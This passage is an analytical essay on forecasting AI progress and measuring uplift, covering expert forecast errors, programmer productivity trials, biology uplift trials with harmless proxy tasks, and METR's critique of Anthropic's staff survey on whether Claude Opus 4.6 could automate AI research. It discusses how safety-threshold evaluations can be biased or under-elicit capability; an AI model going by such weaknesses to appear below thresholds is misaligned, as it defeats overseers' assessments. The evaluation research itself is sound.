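Forecasts made later, when progress was plain to see, were often still too low. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected. A commenter pointed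 out that this meant solving five of 15 problems, so the score is imprecise.

In spring 2026, the panel predicted AI's time horizon, the length of software tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. The time horizon was then about an hour and a half. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. While the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

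The same survey repeated a question from nine months earlier about how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity ranks 8 and agriculture 9. The experts' average answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Forecasters seem to revise their broad views slowly, whether AI did less or more than they expected.

On some questions, superforecasters are no longer more cautious than experts. Their median date for AI that can reliably do eight-hour tasks is 2028, while the experts' is 2030.

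Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked a wider set of forecasts, including his own as a member of the panel. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

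Todd blames part of his own error on how he read the scores. Near the bottom of a test, progress is closer to exponential than linear, so a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much improvement as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a gain of two points last year and expects two more this year will soon be predicting scores that are too low.

Some forecasters did well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analyzed forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress.

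| | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

This record is evidence that AI test scores can be forecast to some degree. Among the tests, however, the largest error was in cybersecurity, where safety thresholds depend on accurate forecasts. Some forecasters had expected companies to be reluctant to report high cybersecurity scores.

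Forecasts can also overestimate the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over AI research within about two years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who had both helped write the scenario, later raised that figure to 75%. Their very aggressive forecast was still closer than the forecast that a Millennium Prize problem would be solved in 2054.

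### Programmers who thought AI had sped them up

METR's developer trial in early 2025 shows the opposite error more starkly than the laboratory trial does. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or banned AI for each task and compared how long the tasks took. Both the programmers and outside experts had predicted AI would save time, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

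Bowley (2026) notes in *METR's developer productivity research* that the programmers still believed afterward that AI had sped them up, when it had slowed them down. They had just done the work, in their own field, both with and without AI. If they could mistake a slowdown for a speedup, an expert who tries a model for a few days and reports that it would help an attacker could make the same kind of mistake.

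METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and newer tools. For the ten who had been in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include a slowdown, but METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the data showed.

Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to join METR's trial, and 30% to 50% of those who did join held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. This can make the measured time saving much too low. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on 70 tasks and 60% on another 30 of the same length. The average saving is 21.5%, but if programmers withhold the 30 tasks where AI helps most, the trial finds a saving of only 5%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably kept more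 people away.

In its February progress report, METR (2026) concluded that newer models materially speed up programmers. The 2025 predictions of a speedup were wrong about the tools of early 2025 but may have become right within about a year.

The programmers were also somewhat able to predict which tasks AI would help with. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the second trial and estimated a 12% speedup on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. People may be better at ranking tasks by how much AI helps than at estimating the size of the benefit.

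A newer design compares two AI models, so no one has to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants each spent eight hours making the same program run faster, using one of two Claude models that METR randomly assigned. People with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. This design can measure how much one model adds over another, but not how either compares with no AI, which is the comparison most weapons thresholds rely on.

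Hong and colleagues asked participants in the laboratory trial how helpful they thought AI models were. Over six weeks, people with models came to think the models were less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped, though both groups had the same difficult tasks. An assessor who has watched novices struggle without AI could easily overestimate how much it would help.

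### Do experts overrate what test scores mean in practice?

One explanation for the two kinds of error is that experts underrate how fast AI will improve on tests but overrate how much a good score helps people in practice. Superforecasters fit this pattern, giving low odds to the test results AI achieved, while the median superforecaster predicted three times as many successes with models as the laboratory trial found. The two sets of forecasts came mostly from different people in different years, so the comparison is rough.

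AI models' test results have differed from their usefulness in practice. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That summer, novices with leading models completed core laboratory tasks no more often than novices without them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a considerable gap between what digital tests suggested and what models achieved in the laboratory. In programming, MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports on research in which people with AI tools wrote much more code but did not release as much new software.

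Revenue doesn't fit the explanation, because it is a practical outcome and forecasters greatly underestimated it. The 421 forecasters in the Epoch AI analysis were close on several tests but predicted only about half the actual revenue. Todd found the same error in superforecasters, who expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Customers may pay for AI before it makes them much more productive, as the programmers who felt faster might have done, but that alone seems unlikely to explain this much revenue.

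The 421 forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" in 2025, and it did. Epoch AI concludes that they had underestimated how much models could help novices. But this forecast is harder to interpret, because the rating is an expert judgment rather than a measurement of how much models help novices. A forecaster could have correctly doubted that models helped novices much and still been wrong about the rating.

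Timing may explain the errors as much as the difference between tests and practice does. The forecasts for both trials were about existing models, whereas most of the bad forecasts of test scores were made a year or more ahead. Perhaps people overrate current AI and underrate the AI they will have soon. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need forecasts of practical help several years ahead, and the predictions of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030 are a start. If someone repeats the laboratory trial in 2030 and 40% of the people with models succeed, timing will look like the better explanation.

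For now, I put more weight on the narrower claim that experts overestimated how much the models of 2025 helped people with work that was difficult, hands-on or unfamiliar to AI.

 The evidence for that claim is two trials, and the second developer trial suggests that it may already be out of date for programming.

The two errors can cancel out in a risk estimate, which makes them hard to notice. Suppose an expert gives a 20% chance that models will pass a virology test by a certain year, and believes that passing would triple novices' success rate. The expert's expected gain is then 40% (20% of 200%). If models do pass, and the true effect is the 1.4-fold increase that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task, the actual gain is also 40%, so the forecast is exactly right despite two large errors.

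Once the expert learns that models have passed, correcting only the first error raises the expected gain to 200%, five times the true figure. The experts in the 2025 survey faced the same problem once o3 had matched top virologists, a result to which they had attached a yearly risk of 1.5%. The laboratory trial is a reason for them to choose a lower estimate, but it had only nine successes, too few to determine how much lower.

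## Do uplift trials remove the need for judgment?

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people, instead of leaving it to a guess. But researchers still have to decide whom to test, which tasks to set and how much time to allow, and those decisions can change the result a lot. Two recent biology trials used similar AI models, but one found no clear benefit and the other found a fourfold gain.

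### How a trial works

In an uplift trial, researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about and randomly assign them to work with or without the model. With random assignment, the groups differ in talent, motivation and prior knowledge only by chance. The control group usually has internet access, so a difference in results reflects what the model adds beyond the internet.

Researchers can't ask participants to make a weapon, so they assign a proxy task, which is harmless but requires similar skills. They decide in advance what counts as success. A grader then assesses the work, ideally without knowing which group it came from.

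*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends adding a condition in which the model does the task alone. If the model does better alone than people do with its help, those people are not getting everything they could from it.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site's trial is the largest public test of whether AI helps novices with hands-on biology. Earlier laboratory studies had at most ten participants or were much shorter. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no more than two weeks of experience with the main techniques. They worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Each task had a goal but no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt the tasks as often as they liked.

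One group used models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the random assignment. The organizers then blocked AI tools for the control group. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Hong and colleagues also reported each task separately. Some of the percentages below are calculated from their reported ratios and differences.

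| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

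All six intervals include 1, the value for no effect. The best evidence of a benefit comes from the cell-growing task, where people with models succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. Leaving out people who quit could have biased this comparison, but that is a minor worry because 64 people remained in each group. A bigger worry is that Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes a chance finding more likely.

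The models also seemed to help people get partway through tasks. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher in the group with models. The steps are not independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already completed the first four. An analysis that accounts for this gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

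Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts from a broad range of plausible effects and narrows it using the data. For the three core tasks together, they estimated that AI made success 1.32 times as likely (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35), with a 78% chance that AI helped at all. The raw ratio was 0.79. The estimate rose above 1 because the model treats AI's effects on different tasks as related, so the results for growing cells raise the estimates for the other tasks. It takes judgment to decide whether help with cells is good evidence of help with DNA.

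### What nine successes can show

The main result is a ratio of two small success rates:

(4/77) / (5/76) ≈ 0.79.

The standard error of its logarithm is about

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65,

so a 95% interval runs from 0.79 × *e*^(−1.96 × 0.65) to 0.79 × *e*^(1.96 × 0.65), or from 0.22 to 2.83. Hong and colleagues used a different formula, which handles small counts better, and got 0.24 to 2.62. Anthropic's 2.8-fold line falls between the two upper limits. If a company had applied that line to this trial, its choice of formula could have decided whether the trial ruled out a crossing.

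By either formula, the models could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three-quarters. "No significant uplift" therefore means only that the trial did not establish whether the models helped or hurt. If two more people with models and two fewer without them had succeeded, the ratio of success rates would have been 2.0.

Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the terms 1/4 and 1/5, which depend on how many people succeeded rather than how many took part. More participants help only if they produce more successes. Easier tasks would also produce more successes, but they would be less like the work people worry about.

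Power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, which would have given the trial 90% power. Given the control group's actual success rate, Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, and 73% to detect a tripling.

The number of people needed in each group is roughly

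*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with the model, *z*₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level, and *z*₂ is 1.28 for 90% power or 1.645 for 95%. If 6.6% of the control group succeeds, the required sizes are as follows.

| True uplift | People per group, 90% power | People per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|
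| 2-fold | 350 | 440 |
| 2.8-fold | 130 | 165 |
| 5-fold | 35 | 45 |

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They give fivefold as an example of the smallest uplift worth worrying about. Active Site's trial was large enough by that standard, and its result rules out a fivefold effect. Someone who thinks a twofold uplift is dangerous would need almost six times as many participants. Whether a trial is big enough therefore depends on the threshold, which experts have to choose before the trial starts.

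Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to use equivalence tests before calling a model safe. In an equivalence test, researchers state the largest uplift they would accept and claim safety only if the data exclude anything larger. Active Site's result would pass if the limit were five but not if it were two.

Their preferred measure, the uplift ratio, becomes infinite when nobody in the control group succeeds, and they treat this as a sign of a new capability that needs the highest level of scrutiny. But in a trial of this size, one lucky person with a model could trigger that scrutiny. Reporting the difference in percentage points as well would make such a fluke obvious.

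### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternately with and without models. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without models, and most did one long task each.

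Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The commentary *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so people with models still got most answers wrong. (Those rounded figures give a ratio of 3.4, so the 4.16 probably includes a statistical adjustment.) The gain is still important if a single correct answer is enough to cause harm.

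The laboratory trial's estimate for a typical task was 1.4-fold. Its upper limit of 2.62 was just below the computer study's lower limit of 2.63, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Better models don't explain it either, since both studies included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most likely explanation is that the tasks were different.

The common claim that AI helps with knowledge but not manual skill is true, but it doesn't explain a smaller *ratio* between success rates with and without a model. If a model quadruples the share of novices who have a correct plan, and a fifth of people with a correct plan can carry it out, the model also quadruples the share who succeed. The ratio shrinks if the people the model helps are worse than others at carrying out a plan, or if the control group has other ways to find one.

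The control group in the laboratory had other ways to find the right method. Participants had weeks to learn from their mistakes, and both groups called YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. If 80% of novices can eventually find the right method by watching videos and trying again, a model can raise that share by a factor of 1.25 at most, even if it quadruples their scores on a written test of the same knowledge. The two trials' results can therefore both be accurate.

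### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Many people who doubt that AI could help a novice make a biological weapon argue that, even with perfect instructions, a beginner would fail for lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from practice. In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) warn that this belief may create a false sense of security. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 about producing a live virus and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that models can already guide motivated people toward biological weapons.

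Risk estimates depend on how often people overcome the barrier, and one successful bomber shows only that it is possible. Brent and McKelvey also judged the instructions rather than how well beginners could follow them. When Active Site gave novices newer models and eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, 73 of 77 failed to complete the core tasks.

But the trial doesn't fully support the skeptics either. More than half of the novices without AI managed to grow cells, which biologists usually learn to do from a mentor. Some failures that seemed to come from poor manual skill turned out to come from bad planning.

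*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the DNA task using participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In the original records, 56 people with access to models had requested the right materials but only 12 finished the task, so the hands-on work seemed to be the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of which were right. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong materials and another four used the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. That is a success rate of 41%, compared with 21% when all 56 are counted.

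Sixty people had requested materials for the task. If good advice had given all of them a 41% chance, about 25 would have succeeded, 1.8 times the control group's rate. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who spotted the right plan were likely to be more capable in other ways too. Still, better advice could remove some of the barrier without anyone becoming more skilled. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, but in November 2026 they still described larger uplift as a possible result of future trials.

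In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), Jia and six colleagues at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio argue that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that are easy and hard to learn. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They think the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. As evidence that many people can acquire these skills, they cite the 7,500 students who compete each year in iGEM, an engineering biology competition.

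Those students usually have teachers and a working laboratory, which a lone attacker might not. The claim about the simplest route is also an expert judgment, which a trial with harmless tasks can't check. But Jia and colleagues are right to separate the skills. Even among the three core tasks, novices' success rates without AI ranged from 55% for growing cells to 12% for producing the virus. An assessor who applies one general discount for tacit knowledge will therefore misjudge at least some of the tasks.

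Automation could weaken the barrier further. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain written requests into experiments and coordinate the equipment that performs them. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare its supplies and fix some equipment failures. The laboratory's published demonstrations don't show that a novice could use it for dangerous work.

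Tacit knowledge was probably a real barrier for novices in 2025, but a lower one than the main result suggests. Part of the apparent barrier was actually bad advice from the models, and that part should disappear as models improve.

### Where judgment comes back in

Each stage of a trial requires decisions that can push the result in one direction.

| Decision | How it can mislead | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
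| Proxy task | Too much uplift if it leaves out stages where AI helps little; too little if it leaves out stages where AI helps a lot | Test whether it predicts results on similar tasks |
| Participants | Wrong estimate if they differ from likely attackers | Test several levels of skill |
| Control group | Too much uplift if its tools are poor; too little if it secretly uses AI | Good tools, and software that blocks and records AI use |
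| Grading | Toward what the graders expect | Blinded graders, agreement statistics |
| Time allowed | Too much or too little uplift | Preregistration, results at several points in time |
| Capability elicitation | Too little uplift | More training, and a test of the model alone |
| Newer models | Usually too little uplift | Repeat trials |
| Real-world risk | Either direction | A written list of assumptions for others to challenge |

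Preregistration means recording the plan before collecting data, so that researchers can't pick the most flattering outcome afterward, but it doesn't prevent every later change. After Active Site's trial ended, the researchers cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original target, because the materials they had supplied made that target unrealistic. They made the change before learning who was in which group, so they couldn't have chosen the new target to favor either group. Public plans can also reveal dangerous details, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes keep a restricted registry.

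One proposed test of a proxy task is whether results on it explain, for instance, more than 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks. That is a modest requirement, since a proxy could pass and leave almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Researchers can run the test only on other harmless tasks, so an expert still has to judge how similar the proxy is to making a weapon.

Active Site's participants were beginners in the laboratory but not typical members of the public. Half studied biological subjects, and those who took a reasoning test averaged about 115, compared with a population average of 100. Participants with higher scores had more success growing cells, so a random sample of adults would probably have done worse. Trained biologists would presumably do much better. They account for about three-quarters of the expected releases without AI in Righetti's estimates,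 but a trial with novices can't show how much AI helps them.

The control group raises similar problems. Four of its 76 members admitted occasionally using AI, which would make uplift look smaller, although excluding them didn't change the conclusions. Researchers also can't blind participants to whether they have a model, because no placebo for one exists. People without a model may get discouraged and try less hard, which would make uplift look larger.

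Graders need more care when the outcome is a written plan, as in Anthropic's acquisition trial, than when an instrument counts living cells. Even blinded graders may recognize a model's writing style, so it would help to put all plans into the same format first. Two graders should also score the same plans independently. A common measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa,

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

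where *p*ₒ is how often they agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If two graders each call 10 of 100 plans workable and agree on 90 of the 100, that sounds excellent. But they would agree on about 82 by chance, so *κ* is only 0.44, and they agree on just five of the 15 plans that either of them called workable. A high kappa would be reassuring about scatter but not about bias, because two graders with the same mistaken idea of what works will agree with each other.

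A trial's time limit affects how much uplift it measures. If a model makes people twice as fast, many more of them may finish by a tight deadline, but success rates will be the same if everyone has time to finish. In the laboratory trial, half of the people with models had succeeded at growing cells by about day 31, compared with about day 45 for those without. On harder tasks, a short trial can hide uplift because hardly anyone in either group finishes. Eight weeks is long for a trial, but a determined attacker could take a year.

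### Getting less from a model than it can do

Trials understate uplift when participants fail to draw out what a model can do. In the computer study, models working alone often beat novices using models, so the novices were missing correct answers that the models could have given them. Safeguards don't seem to have been the main reason, since about 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed. The novices may have asked poor questions or failed to recognize good answers.

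The laboratory participants varied widely in how they used AI. Some barely used it, and 40% never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of struggling cells might have been the quickest way to get help. Heavier users weren't clearly more successful at growing cells, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a benefit. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models handled badly written questions much worse than 2026 models do, so people may need less skill to use newer models.

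Whether this is an error depends on the question. Clumsy use is part of the answer if a company wants to know how much a model would help an ordinary beginner. But the same trial gives too low an estimate of how much the model could help a determined attacker, who might practice for months or get a ready-made tool from someone more skilled. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst case. Adding a group with weeks of coaching and tools built by experts would give a better idea of the worst case.

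### From last year's model to this year's

A large uplift trial takes months, and companies release new models faster. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By the end of that period, 44% of the findings had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. Most of the findings that disappeared were about failures that newer models no longer show. The study tested models, not people using them, but a trial's finding that AI didn't help novices much is also about what models fail to do, so it may not hold for newer models either.

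Vaccaro and colleagues propose estimating uplift for new models from their scores on public tests and running human trials only as occasional checks. To do this, researchers would fit

*U* = *β*₁*B*₁ + *β*₂*B*₂ + … + *β*ₙ*B*ₙ,

where *U* is uplift, each *B* is a test score and each *β* is that score's estimated effect on uplift. The idea is sensible, but biology doesn't yet have the data for it. Estimating even three effects reliably would take many more than three comparable trials, and Active Site's is the only hands-on one of its size. New models also tend to score higher than any model in past trials, so the formula would be least reliable for the models that companies most want to assess.

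Even a perfect trial of the newest model would leave out part of an attack. Active Site provided the laboratory and materials, and participants did each task separately instead of using the product of one in the next. An attacker would also have to find supplies and link the steps together. If AI makes success at the laboratory work 1.4 times as likely and doubles an attacker's chance of getting through the missing stages, the total uplift is 2.8-fold, which would reach Anthropic's threshold. If it doesn't help with those stages, the total stays at 1.4. The trial didn't measure AI's effect on the missing stages, so an expert has to estimate it.

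## What can a survey of a company's own staff show?

Staff who use a model all day can give an opinion on it long before an uplift trial could finish. In February 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its staff when it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet take over AI research. METR later reviewed the survey in detail, including questions that Anthropic had not published.

### When the tests stopped helping

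Anthropic's threshold at the time was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. Anthropic had two sets of automated tests that could show a model was still below this threshold. In the first set, models improve machine-learning code, and Opus 4.6 passed the cutoffs on most tasks. It made one piece of code run 427 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup. The 427-fold result depended on an experimental scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work. With the standard scaffold, the model's best result was 190-fold.

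The second set contains small versions of research projects that Anthropic's staff have worked on. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, above the threshold of 0.6. According to Anthropic's February report, the threshold came from the test designer's judgment. The score also involves judgment, because it is an average that gives more weight to tasks Anthropic considers better or more relevant. Suppose a model scores 0.70 on one half of the tasks and 0.52 on the other. It gets 0.61 if the halves are weighted equally, which is above the threshold, but 0.59 if they are weighted 40% and 60%, which is below it.

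Anthropic had set the line low enough to be confident that any model below it could not replace a researcher, while a model above it needed a closer look. Opus 4.6 passed the line, and Claude Opus 4.5 had already scored 0.604. The tests therefore no longer provided evidence that the models fell short, but they didn't show that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher.

Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher in their area within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users, whose jobs may be unusually easy to automate, so this one included people in infrastructure and maintenance. But lighter users know less about what the model can do.

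Eleven people said that a replacement was unlikely within three months, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted the five people in the last two groups and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. It rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low". In *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), a commentary on the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz summed up his reaction to the use of a staff survey as "Yikes".

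Anthropic had not decided in advance how many yes answers would mean that the model had crossed the threshold, beyond broadly expecting "many" from most or all parts of the company. Five of the 16 answers were yes (31%), which could count as many or few, and the people deciding which could already see the answers.

### METR's objections

METR calls an issue minor if it is very unlikely to change the main conclusion, significant if it adds meaningful uncertainty without changing that conclusion, and critical if it probably would change it. It found no critical issues. The ratings below are METR's, but most of the bias names come from the psychology literature.

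| Feature of the survey or its summary | Bias it invites | METR's rating |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer on offer was "<50% chance" | Overconfidence, if readers take "under 50%" to mean "no" | Significant |
| The title and opening text announced the survey's purpose | Demand effect: people give the answer they think the asker wants | Minor |
| A table asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see" | Anchoring on the company's expectation | Minor (rated together with the title) |
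| Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more risk | One-sided correction, and pressure to conform | Minor |
| Anthropic counted one missing answer as a no | Confirmation bias: unclear evidence counts as support | Significant |
| Only 16 people took part | None, but more random scatter | Minor |
| Staff judged how AI affects their own work | Poor calibration, in either direction | Significant |
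| The risk report left out the word "modest" before "scaffolding" | Overconfidence, because the result sounds stronger | Minor |

The survey's title included "ASL 4", the stricter safety level Anthropic was considering, and the first sentence called the survey a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. METR thinks staff may have leaned somewhat toward answers that would rule the level out, although it doesn't object to telling people the survey's purpose, and the sentence mentions both possible outcomes.

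The table's wording seems worse. Staff had to say which abilities of an entry-level researcher "we don't expect to see" in the model within three months. Anyone who expected to see all of them had to reject the question's premise to answer it. An employer's stated expectation is also a more persuasive anchor than a random number, because the employer might have relevant information.

Anthropic had a good reason to contact several of the five, because their answers didn't fit together. For example, they said the model could replace a researcher but probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic reports that, when asked, all five either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But people can also misread a question in the other direction, and the follow-ups couldn't find those mistakes among the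 eleven who had said "unlikely".

Suppose four of 16 people believe that a model can do the job, and a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. One believer says no and three doubters say yes, so the survey records six yes answers. If the company questions only those six people, it finds the three mistakes and reports three believers instead of four. In this example, following up only on the yes answers gives a more accurate count than not following up at all, but the remaining error makes the model look less capable than people think it is.

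One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the answer as a no. METR described the result more accurately, saying that one participant didn't directly answer and the other fifteen put the chance below 50%.

One answer matters in a survey this small. If 16 people picked at random all say no, the share of all technical staff who would say yes could still be as high as

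1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 17%

at 95% confidence. If one of the 16 says yes, the limit rises to about 26%. Anthropic chose its participants for variety rather than at random, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

METR also doubts that people can judge AI's effect on their own work, since the programmers in its 2025 trial overestimated how much AI had helped them. Anthropic's staff estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Differences between their jobs must explain some of that spread, but probably not all of it. If the staff erred in the same direction as the programmers, they overrated the model, which would partly offset the survey features that made it look weaker. Overall, the survey was probably still biased toward ruling the threshold out, but nobody can say by how much.

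Two further objections, both rated significant, concern Anthropic's argument rather than its survey. One is that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing any researcher. Suppose researchers spend 80% of their time writing code, running experiments and analyzing results, and 20% deciding what to study. If AI did the first part instantly, they could finish

1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

times as many projects. A shortage of computing power would reduce that gain in practice, but it could still be large, and all 16 people could truthfully have answered no.

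The other objection is that Anthropic's rating covered research in every field, while its evidence was about AI research. Anthropic treats AI research as an early warning for other fields. METR thinks this is probably right but wants an explicit argument, such as a comparison of AI and expert performance in each field.

### What "under 50%" leaves open

Sixteen people who all put the chance at 2% would have given exactly the same answers in Anthropic's survey as sixteen who all put it at 40%. If the company adds safeguards at any probability above 10%, only the first group's belief would justify doing without them.

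The form also hides minority views. If 14 people put the probability at 1% and two put it at 45%, all 16 look the same on the form, even though the average is 6.5% and the two worried people may know something the others don't.

The original answers were more informative than the corrected ones. If the eleven who said "unlikely" all meant 0%, and the other five all meant only 50%, the average would be

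(11 × 0% + 5 × 50%) / 16 ≈ 16%.

That is the lowest average consistent with the first answers, and it is above 10%. After the follow-ups, the lowest possible average was zero. A few private conversations therefore removed the survey's only numerical sign of concern, and METR saw only summaries of those conversations.

An average of these answers isn't quite the probability that the model had crossed the threshold, because each person was judging a different job. A model might be able to replace a junior engineer who tunes code for speed but not one who designs experiments, so two people could disagree and both be right.

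METR recommends adding an answer such as "<1% chance", or letting people write any percentage. It also recommends neutral wording, a larger sample, and a description of how much access each person had to the model and for how long. With those changes, the key question might read:

> What is the probability, from 0% to 100%, that within three months, with modest improvements to scaffolding and tools, Claude Opus 4.6 could do all the work of an entry-level researcher in your area? Which parts of that job could it do, and which could it not? How long have you used this version of the model, and with which tools?

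The survey's title would name only the model and the topic. Some people would still write 50% when they have no idea, so the company should also ask for reasons. METR's recommendations don't cover how to follow up, but contacting everyone, or a random few from each side, would avoid correcting answers on only one side. Anthropic should also decide what average answer would count as crossing the threshold before it sees any responses.

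Even a well-written survey would still be about whether AI could replace a junior researcher, but the greater danger may be faster AI progress. METR suggests tracking progress more directly, by measuring how efficiently AI developers turn computing power into capability and how much they spend on different inputs to research.

### Why the conclusion was probably right

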